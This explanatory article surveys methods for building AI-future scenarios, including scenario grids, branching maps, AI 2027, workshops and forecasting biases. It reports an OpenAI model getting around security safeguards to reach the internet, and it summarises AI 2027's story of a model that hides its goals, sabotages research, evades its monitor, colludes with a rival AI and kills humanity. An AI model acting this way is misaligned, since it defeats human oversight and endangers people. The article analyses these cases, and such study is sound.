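# Scenarios for how AI could change society, and how to decide what future to want

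## What a scenario is, and what choosing a future involves

Scenarios of AI's social effects describe how work, government, science and daily life could change as machines take over tasks that people now do. Researchers, companies, military planners and novelists write them. In some, AI spreads slowly over decades, as electricity spread through factories, while in others machines overtake every human institution within a few years. A separate literature, mostly philosophy and political theory, deals with which of these futures people should try to reach, who should have a say in that, and how much people alive today owe to future generations.

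No known method reliably predicts AI's future. Avin (2024) reached this conclusion in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* after reviewing methods ranging from science fiction to expert surveys to role-play. He still thought they were worth using because they widen the range of futures people consider, so fewer developments come as a surprise, and give people a common language for arguing about which futures to aim for and which to avoid. He also warned that people tend to focus on utopia and ruin and neglect the many possibilities in between.

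### Forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

A forecast is about whether most adults will be paid to work in 2045, a scenario is about how that could happen, and a recommendation is about whether it should. Mistaking one for another causes a good deal of confusion.

A forecast is the probability of a precisely defined outcome. For example, a forecaster might say there is a 70 percent chance that more than half of all adults in the United States will do at least one hour of paid work in the second week of June 2045. In 2045 somebody can check whether they did. But nobody can tell from the number what would have to happen for most adults to be out of work, or which events along the way should change the forecaster's mind.

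A scenario is a consistent account of how events could unfold from stated assumptions, with or without a probability attached. In one illustrative scenario, AI systems learn to do nearly all office work by 2032. Firms with large human staffs lose customers to firms without them, robots spread into warehouses and care homes, governments tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, and by 2045 three in ten adults have a paid job. In a second scenario, the same AI systems exist in 2032, but hospitals, courts and banks take twenty years to rebuild their procedures around them, and licensing rules still require a human signature on most decisions. In 2045 most adults still have jobs, though many of the jobs are new. Both scenarios are internally consistent. They diverge on how quickly organisations change, so a reader who compares them can look for evidence on that. AI 2027, which the AI Futures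 Project published in 2025, is a well-known scenario in which change happens very fast.

A recommendation is a claim about what should happen, such as "governments should keep most adults in paid work" or "governments should stop tying income to jobs." Knowing how likely an outcome is cannot establish that it should happen. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came close to making a recommendation in November 2026. He suggested that some uses of AI that automate a job from end to end may need to slow down or pause so that workers have time to adapt, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. A recommendation can also take the form of a story, as in AI 2040. Such a story is usually called a normative scenario, and its authors can recommend a path without thinking that anyone is likely to take it.

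Forecasters who seem to disagree are often predicting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction, distinguishes when an AI system with some ability first exists, when products and workplaces widely use it, and when it measurably affects productivity, employment or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first of these dates and economists the third. So a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within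 two months of its launch), so that delay is weak evidence of how long AI's economic effects will take.

Small differences in wording can also change a forecast by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about two similar-sounding milestones. The median estimate was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116, 69 years later. Those dates had moved 13 and 48 years closer since a survey only a year earlier, as Sarma and colleagues note, so they should not be relied on heavily. Avin would treat any such survey as a record of what experts currently believe, since all its estimates could be wrong in the same way. Neither milestone can be used to answer the question about 2045. People might keep paid jobs that machines could do, because customers prefer a person or the law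 requires one, and they might lose jobs well before machines can do everything.

Even a perfect forecast would not determine what anyone should do, because two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a government official and a venture capitalist weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

### The basic terms

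Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar, defining a superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. By that definition, a machine that outperformed every living physicist individually would not qualify if a laboratory of thousands could still achieve more. They add that even a system far above human level would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can count on it to cure ageing or restore the climate.

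Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, its users or humanity intend. These intentions can conflict, as when a company wants its chatbot to keep customers talking and the customers want to do other things. Alignment also doesn't guarantee human control. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

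An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. AI speeds up research, which yields systems that are faster, more capable, or cheap enough to run in greater numbers, and those systems speed up research further. How explosive this gets depends on the kind of growth. Under exponential growth, a quantity always takes the same time to double. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, the first doubling might take a year, the next six months, and the next three. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, the quantity would become infinite within two years, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and expect frictions to slow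 growth at some point, bending the curve into an S, but they say nobody knows where that would happen for automated AI research. If growth slowed only late, a great deal could still change in a short time.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. Extinction is a matter of fact, but the second part of the definition depends on a view about what the future could have been worth. Without such a view, we can't say that a comfortable, peaceful but permanently unfree world is a catastrophe.

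### Where AI stands

At the start of December 2026, AI systems do part of the work of building AI. Amodei, who has inside knowledge and a stake in the matter, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Models also do research outside software. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits for eight computational tasks in a loop with an automated evaluator, without human input between rounds, and that some of the designs improved on published ones by a factor of ten or more, as summarised in Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Amodei distinguishes this kind of help from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no people involved, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la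 IA de frontera* explains. The developers are now openly discussing how to slow down, and to a small degree are doing it. In September, OpenAI held up training of its most powerful models after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. On 30 November, Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January and said that, after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Choosing what kind of future to build used to be an academic topic, but a handful of companies are now making parts of that choice on a schedule of weeks.

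### Three questions that run together

A recommendation about AI depends on what will happen if nobody intervenes, what people can still change, and what is worth wanting. For example, someone who suggests slowing some automation for workers' sake presumably thinks that jobs would otherwise disappear faster than people can retrain, that a company or a government can slow the process without a competitor simply carrying on, and that a gentler transition is worth the wait for cheaper goods and better medicines. An opponent might reject any one of these claims, and the two sides will make no progress until they work out which one they disagree about.

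Disagreements about what happens by default are about facts, however hard the facts are to get. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes two schools of thought. One treats AI as a "normal technology" that will spread like the printing press or the internet, with time for people to adapt and for conventional policy to work; the other expects superintelligence. Voters, unions, courts and companies react to events all the time, and a firm that delays its own model has already intervened. An author who describes what happens "if nobody intervenes" therefore has to state which of these reactions the default includes.

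In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

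An ordinary forecast doesn't show whether policy could change the outcome. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that most adults lack paid work in 2045 at 40 percent. She might think the chance is 60 percent if governments do nothing and 20 percent if they act, and that they are equally likely to do either (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40). A colleague who believes policy makes no difference could also arrive at 40 percent. Their forecasts match, but only she has a reason to push for government action. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions, in which they estimate how an outcome would change under different policies.

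People who share a fear can also disagree about what can be changed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) agrees with Amodei that development should slow, but doubts that a slowdown within one country could make the risk very small. He thinks reducing the risk that much would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. They disagree mostly about how long the safety research will take and what other governments would accept, and better evidence could settle some of this.

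Evidence is less help in deciding what is worth wanting than in predicting what will happen. Imagine two people, Ruth and Daniel, who both expect the scenario in which three adults in ten have a paid job in 2045 and everyone else lives comfortably on a public income. Ruth looks forward to it. She says most people work because they need the money, and in this scenario they would have the money and their time as well. Daniel wants to prevent it. He thinks a job gives people a place where others depend on them, and he worries that a government that pays everyone's income can also stop paying it.

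Daniel's worry about the payments is a prediction, and Ruth can answer it with evidence or a constitutional guarantee. Suppose she convinces him that the income is safe. If he then changes his mind, they never disagreed about what to want. If he still objects because he thinks a life in which nobody needs your work is a poorer one, they do disagree about that, and no further forecast will settle it. Real disputes can be tested the same way, by granting the other side its facts and seeing what disagreement remains. OpenAI's leaders partly agree with Daniel in a statement quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. Whether or not they are right, their claim is about what to want rather than what will happen.

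Amodei applied the test to himself in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, had reported on a dispute over whether people should willingly hand authority to superintelligent systems, and had linked the idea to Anthropic. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he held such a view. His reply, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, starts from an old defence of autocracy, that it decides faster and better than democracy does. He doubts this, but argues that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He applies the same reasoning to government by AI, so no demonstration that machines govern well would change his mind, though it would have to persuade someone who cares only about how well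 the decisions turn out. Amodei has no comparable objection in principle to machines that drive cars or design drugs, but Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, points out that the industry finds it increasingly hard to keep such uses separate from government by AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised a similar question for everybody else on 30 November, when he wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, to help set thresholds. If that works, engineers could tell how close a system is to a limit, but someone else would still have to tell them where the limit should be.

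## How scenarios of AI's effects are built

Planners borrowed the word "scenario" from the film business. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, was studying how a war with hydrogen bombs might start and end. Nobody had fought one, so he had no past cases and wrote out imaginary sequences of events instead. A sequence might go from a crisis over Berlin to a misread warning, a limited strike, and the choices facing each government the next morning. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener explained that these sequences direct attention to causes and to the points where somebody has to decide. A sequence could do that even if it never happened.

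Pierre Wack brought the technique to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. By his own account, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, his first attempt failed. His team combined the obvious uncertainties about oil into several possible outcomes, but Shell's managers found these useless because they already knew that prices might rise or fall. Wack then looked at each exporting country. Some had small populations and already earned more from oil than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising production. Meanwhile, demand in the rich countries kept growing. He concluded that a steep price rise was almost certain and that only its timing and trigger were uncertain. He presented this argument to Shell's managers in 1972. In October 1973 Arab exporters cut production, and within three months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Most of this story comes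 from Shell's own planners, who had reason to tell it favorably. But scenario planners still use Wack's main distinction between developments that are already under way, which belong in every scenario, and those that could still go either way.

People build most AI scenarios using one of four methods, starting with a list of uncertainties, a chain of questions, the present day, or a group of people in a room.

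### Crossed uncertainties

The simplest method takes two things that matter and that nobody knows, gives each of them two possible answers, and combines the answers. Suppose a planner wants to think about paid work in 2045, and picks the speed at which AI improves and the speed at which organisations change. As an illustration, she might get these four futures:

| | Organisations change slowly | Organisations change fast |
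| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI improves slowly** | Offices look much as they did in 2026, with better software | Nearly every firm uses AI assistants, and most adults have jobs that the assistants have changed |
| **AI improves fast** | Machines could do most office work, but courts, hospitals and banks still employ people to do it | Three adults in ten have a paid job |

The planner's choice of two axes largely determines which futures her readers will see. Her current axes don't specify how the other seven adults live in the bottom right-hand box, so her story could give them a comfortable public income or leave them in poverty. If she replaces the second axis with one for who receives the income from AI, those two cases fall in different boxes and she can compare them, but the world of capable machines and slow-moving hospitals no longer has its own box. Neither grid has a box for a war over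 Taiwan's chip factories or for AI systems that resist control.

Adding axes helps, but each new yes-or-no uncertainty doubles the number of combinations. A third raises it from four to eight, and nine make 512, which is too many to write up. In morphological analysis, the builder shortens such a list by striking out combinations that contradict themselves and grouping the rest into a few types.

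The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used this procedure for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). It began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI, then dropped those too far up or down the chain of causes. CFG cut job loss because it depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes, and public backlash because it matters mainly through what it leads to, such as a treaty. Nine factors remained, each defined strictly enough to get a yes or no answer. For instance, "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster, and a "multilateral AI safety agreement" must include at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the EU and China.

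CFG then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to exclude. It ruled out an all-out AI race between the American and Chinese governments without automated research, because it thought neither government would make AI a top security priority without the runaway gains. It also ruled out failed alignment without automated research, since weaker systems with the wrong goals would do less harm. CFG decided that, without a treaty, one developer could not be a year ahead of all others while the American lead over China was under a year. Finally, it left out worlds with powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) but no large-scale misuse of them. It did this to keep the set small and because it judged misuse more relevant to policy, not because it considered those worlds unlikely.

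These four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG may have applied other rules that it doesn't list, but it must have relied heavily on judgement to get from hundreds of combinations to the ten storylines it first drafted, so the procedure is less mechanical than it looks. Its advantage is that CFG had to write down its exclusions, so a reader who expects open models to do little harm can see which rule excluded that future.

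Twenty experts, none of them directly from the AI industry, then commented on drafts. CFG had assumed that a state-backed AI race would end in acute conflict, but the experts' feedback led it to add an ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff. CFG also revised its fastest scenario when DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released strong open models, giving it an ending with many developers around the world.

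The published version, CFG's *The future of AI*, sorts the scenarios by two variables: whether automated research makes progress fast or progress stays gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. These variables allow only four combinations, but CFG has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. So the scenarios came from the longer list of factors, and the two variables help readers navigate them.

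Plateau has two endings, which depend on whether one training run succeeds. AI companies run short of good training data, and in early 2027 the leading one, the fictional FrontierAI, bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In the ending "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, but cheap and useful tools spread, and people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later a rival releases a comparable open-weight model, and by December outsiders have removed its safeguards. Automated hacking overwhelms retailers and town governments, and nobody can recall a model that is already on the internet. The technical success leads to the worse of the two worlds, which might surprise a reader who ranks futures by how fast AI improves.

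The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) grew out of a similar exercise. For the first version, in 2023, officials and more than 70 experts chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Checks for consistency left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 version scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on six dimensions:

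- capability
- distribution and model access, meaning how many companies and countries compete at the frontier and who can use their systems
- security, which covers both control of AI and protection against misuse
- adoption
- labour displacement
- global cooperation

Two societies with equally capable AI can be very different in 2030. In the scenario Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, and the scores in the order above are 1, 3, 4, 1, 1 and 3. Open Frontier also scores 1 on capability, but it scores 5 on distribution and 2 on security. In that scenario, open models have nearly caught up with closed ones, which makes countries less dependent on American companies but also gives criminals better tools.

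Labour displacement became a separate dimension only in 2026, after reviewers pointed out that the old adoption axis mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. Two of the new scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, differ on just this point. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people still oversee most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of office workers and much of the profit goes abroad. Augmented Growth had no counterpart in 2023.

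The British scale also partly reflects Wack's distinction between what is predetermined and what is uncertain. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so every scenario includes further progress and only the amount varies.

The Government Office for Science's scenarios leave out some combinations. The office generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, though it acknowledges that law, habit or limited access could prevent this. Only one scenario, Take-Off, has AI that outperforms experts at virtually everything, and in it the systems have concealed goals and the great powers are racing. No scenario shows superhuman AI that people have managed to make safe. The office also deliberately left British government action out of every scenario, so that departments can test their own policies against each one.

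Neither CFG nor the British government says how likely its scenarios are. Combining yes-or-no answers also leaves out the order of events. For example, "Scalable alignment: yes" and "automated AI research: yes" describe both a world in which researchers learned to control advanced AI before they built it and one in which they learned afterwards. CFG wrote its stories year by year partly to include such dynamics.

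### Branching questions

Scenario builders can avoid many meaningless combinations by asking each question only where earlier answers make it relevant. Fernando Borretti's *Possible Futures* (2026), posted on his blog in November, is built this way. He first asks whether superintelligence arrives. If it doesn't, he asks whether weaker AI still automates nearly all jobs. If it doesn't, AI and human labour keep complementing each other, and most people are fine. If it does, almost all income comes from capital or welfare, and people's wealth at the time of the change fixes their place in society.

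If superintelligence does arrive, Borretti's map branches on whether people solve alignment. If they fail, the outcome depends on how little the AI cares about them. It might destroy humanity in pursuit of its own goals, or it might mostly leave people alone and go off to another star. If they succeed, the outcome depends on what they have aligned the AI to. An AI that follows an impersonal system of values becomes a single ruler over everyone, and it begins by preventing anybody from building a rival. If AI follows its operator's intentions instead, the number of such systems matters. One gives its operator a world state, a few lead to a concentration of power, and many lead to what he calls MAD World, a name that recalls the Cold War nuclear standoff.

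Two more futures branch off directly from the present. In one, somebody causes a catastrophe, perhaps by accident, with AI that obeys orders. For example, a legitimate laboratory might use AI to run more experiments on dangerous viruses, and a virus might escape. In the other, countries agree to stop developing superintelligence. That agreement might hold, or it might fail and return everyone to the situation they are in now.

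Crossing all six of Borretti's questions with one another would give 96 combinations, many of them absurd, such as a severe takeover by an AI that never existed. His tree has ten endpoints. Readers can also attach probabilities to its branches, though he gives none himself. For example, setting aside the two early exits, a reader might put superintelligence at 60 percent, alignment in that case at 50, obedience to an operator rather than to values at 70, and a single system at 20. The world state then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 4 percent. If a friend arrives at 20 percent, the two can retrace the branch to find the question on which they differ.

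The weakness is that Borretti asks some questions on only one branch of his map. He asks how many AI systems there are only where they obey their operators, so the map leaves out worlds where several unaligned systems compete or make deals with one another. He asks about jobs only where superintelligence fails to arrive, so the map doesn't cover who would get the income in a world with superintelligence. The map also has no dates, so the same world state counts as one endpoint whether it is reached in 2030 or 2130, although people would have a century longer to prepare if it came in 2130.

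### A single story with numbers behind it

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. They began with the period from the present to mid-2025 and tried to work out what would happen next, continuing until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, told Jasmine Sun in an interview that the events were the team's best guess at what would really happen, which for him distinguishes a scenario forecast from science fiction. At the time of publication, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

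The dates come from two quantitative models. One estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. It starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of coding tasks AI can handle, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person years. The forecasters then allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real work.

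The other model covers what happens after the superhuman coder. For each later milestone, the forecasters estimate how long people would need to reach it without AI, then shorten that time according to how much AI speeds up research. To illustrate with invented numbers, a step that would take human researchers four years takes three months if AI makes the work 16 times faster on average. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. The team thought the pace during that year could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

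A scenario's dates depend heavily on how much extra researchers speed up progress when computing power is scarce. In the scenario AI 2027, 300,000 copies of an AI researcher are thinking at 50 times human speed by September 2027. The company finds better algorithms only about 50 times faster than it would without AI, because it lacks the computing power to test all their ideas. A forecaster who expected the shortage of computing power to slow research more would get later dates from the same method.

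The plot follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each AI model to help build the next. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal its model Agent-2. Agent-3 is the superhuman coder. In July the company sells a smaller version of it to the public, and hiring of new programmers then nearly stops. Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any person. It has learned to succeed at tasks and to look honest, but not to be honest, and it secretly sabotages research that might expose it. Agent-3 monitors it and finds suspicious signs but no proof. In October somebody leaks the safety team's warning to the press. The government and the company then set up a committee to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind.

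In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it and wins officials' trust by being extremely useful. The American and Chinese systems secretly agree to support each other against people. In 2029 a peace treaty replaces both systems with one AI that inherits their distorted values. In mid-2030 this AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

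In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain holds back to develop a safer system, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary in *AI Frontiers*. *AI 2027* explains in a note that the team wrote this ending second and found it harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. How good that outcome is remains open to question, since Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think slowing down is the better choice, but they recommend neither path. They set out what they would prefer in a later scenario, *AI 2040*.

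A continuous story forces its writers to be specific about things that a grid lets them skip, such as who sits on the committee and what evidence it has. But it leaves out everything outside the chosen path. Both endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to October 2027, so neither covers a world in which AI research speeds up less, or in which Agent-4 turns out to be trustworthy. The story also depends heavily on a technical assumption that in March 2027 OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in readable text and start passing themselves long strings of numbers, which human monitors cannot follow. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if AI systems still reason in mostly faithful English when they automate research, people will notice bad goals much more easily, and that the story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic". Inference Magazine's review compares the whole scenario to a backwards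 rationalisation of how a singularity could happen. The team says it wrote forwards, without a target, which partly answers this criticism for the race ending but not for the slowdown ending, which it wrote to reach a good result.

CFG's scenarios provide less independent support for this story than they might seem to. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another AI 2027 writer, both advised CFG, which generally used AI 2027's projections of computing power as an upper limit for its own. Unlike AI 2027, CFG wrote its stories first and then estimated numbers to fit them, so that readers could compare one future with another.

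### Role-play and workshops

Tabletop exercises, like those behind AI 2027, can also produce scenarios on their own. Participants typically play a president, a company head or a rival government. A facilitator describes the situation, the players decide what to do, and the facilitator works out the consequences before the next round. No single author controls the story, and a player trying to win may find a move that an author would have missed.

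When Avin surveyed the available methods, he knew of no realistic role-play exercises about AI's long-term future, and he thought the approach deserved far more attention. His conclusion led to Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI that lets experts and non-experts explore a future together, which a book or a survey cannot do. He also noted that the results depend heavily on the players' expertise and the facilitator's skill, and that a session can stall when some players know much less than others. A session might go differently with other players, so a single one is weak evidence of what governments would do.

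Workshops can also use backcasting, in which participants start with a future they would like and work out how the world could have got there. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants, who included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, received two happy versions of 2045. In "Rising Choir", people have two robots each on average, the world economy has grown twentyfold, and an AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people so that they can govern themselves directly. In "The Singularis", people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week.

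The organisers asked two groups to imagine that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how all this had come about, to most people's surprise. The groups had to say what the key actions were between 2025 and 2030, what helped, and what got in the way. After an hour, a journalist interviewed each group's spokesperson as if the book were real. Over lunch the participants heard histories of machines that replaced workers, of investment booms and crashes, and of the monopolies of the late nineteenth century, and then they revised their stories.

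One group produced a believable route to The Singularis. Patients with chronic diseases ask for AI implants, regulators approve them as treatment, and the treatments gradually become enhancements that healthy people also want. No step requires anyone to decide that humanity should change itself, and it is hard to say at which step a regulator should object. The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario. They doubted that AI could multiply the economy by twenty. Their doubt has some basis, since that would take growth of about 16 percent a year for twenty years. In the afternoon they discussed whether twentieth-century institutions could survive such a change, and the Singularis group discussed how regulation could keep up.

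Lempert and colleagues think the histories widened the discussion and made it more realistic. The extra hours both groups had spent with their material could also explain the change, and no third group spent the day without the histories for comparison. The organisers recommend that later workshops formally test whether history helps, have participants write their own scenarios, and invite a wider range of people, since most of the 12 participants already had some connection to one of the two host organisations.

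Backcasting leaves out futures that nobody would choose, and these organisers deliberately set aside catastrophe. It can also make an attractive future look easier to reach than it is, because participants know from the start that their story must end there. Most of the people who would have to live in that future take no part in describing it. Participants in the Singularis group did object that some people find satisfaction and status in their work and would not welcome a ten-hour week, but nobody in the group could say how many people feel that way.

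## How well scenarios predict and how they mislead

Each detail a writer adds to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. If a story has ten independent steps, each 80 percent likely, all ten will happen only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10), even though a reader would find each step plausible on its own.

The steps in a scenario are rarely independent. If AI takes over AI research, for example, several later events in a fast scenario all become more likely. If ten steps are each 95 percent likely given the earlier ones, all ten will happen about 60 percent of the time. An outcome can also be likely even when a particular story that leads to it is unlikely, because other routes may lead there. Someone who gives the exact plot of *AI 2027* a one in a thousand chance could still think people are likely to lose control of AI.

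### Why detail persuades

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often judge a detailed story more probable than one part of it. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

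Professional forecasters make the same mistake. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman divided 115 analysts into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the suspension would also happen. The typical estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events together. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving the analysts a reason for it.

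Listing the ways something could happen also makes it seem more likely, which is called the unpacking effect. In a 1994 paper, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students what share of deaths in the United States had natural causes. The average answer was 58 percent. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73 percent. A planner who asks for the chance of an AI catastrophe will probably get a lower number than one who asks separately about cyberattacks, engineered viruses and rogue systems and adds up the answers. The higher number isn't necessarily wrong, since the list may remind people of dangers they had forgotten.

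Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored experts' political forecasts for two decades, tested whether working through scenarios has this effect on specialists. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts on Canada for the probability that Quebec would secede, and experts on Japan for the probabilities of different futures for that country, before and after they worked through branching scenarios. Afterwards, they rated so many futures as more likely that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. For example, an expert who began with 60 percent for a united Canada and 40 percent for a break-up might finish with 70 and 60. The error was largest among the open-minded experts who otherwise forecast best, because they could imagine how almost any story might come true.

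Other experiments found that scenarios improve decisions. Paul Schoemaker (1993) had business students estimate ranges for uncertain quantities, and their ranges widened after they built scenarios. That helps because most people's ranges are too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that management students who completed a full scenario exercise were less swayed by the wording of a choice and made better decisions by the study's measure. In field experiments by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), transport planners who had considered several scenarios preferred investments they could adjust later.

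These results are compatible with Tetlock's. Scenarios lead people to take more possibilities seriously, which helps a planner who has prepared for only one future and harms a forecaster who has to divide 100 percent probability among several. But the experiments on decisions didn't run long enough to show whether the choices turned out well.

Readers can avoid being misled by a scenario if they put a probability on every branch and check that the total is 100 percent. It also helps to think in numbers of cases instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents wrongly gave a higher figure for the combination. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 percent made that mistake.

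### The record for AI

Past forecasts of when AI would arrive give little reason to trust new ones. In an analysis cited by Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 such predictions and could not tell experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Scenarios are easier to check than a single arrival date because they contain many intermediate claims.

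Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. His year-by-year forecast correctly predicted training runs that cost $100 million, models that reason in steps of text, and American controls on exports of AI chips. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Alexander is a sympathetic judge, since he worked on AI 2027. The example also involves a selection effect, because people remember the scenario from 2021 that held up and forget the others.

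Kokotajlo underestimated some AI developments and overestimated others. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to change politics a great deal, but according to the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the AI 2027 team has since acknowledged that such propaganda has been less effective than feared.

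The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* more formally. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concludes that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For each measurable prediction, the team estimated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario, so 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. As a rough illustration, the leading company in the scenario was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which gives a pace of two divided by six, or about a third.

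OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The team expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5 percent.

The grade depends on how the team averages these multipliers. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so a plain average would weight that topic heavily. The team averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58 to 66 percent depending on the type of average. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

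Dividing the time to each event in the scenario by this percentage gives an adjusted date. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, that would take 1.75 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.3 years, which moves the date to mid-2027. At 60 percent, it moves to early 2028. This calculation assumes that the world is following the same path more slowly, so the new date means little if the world is on a different path.

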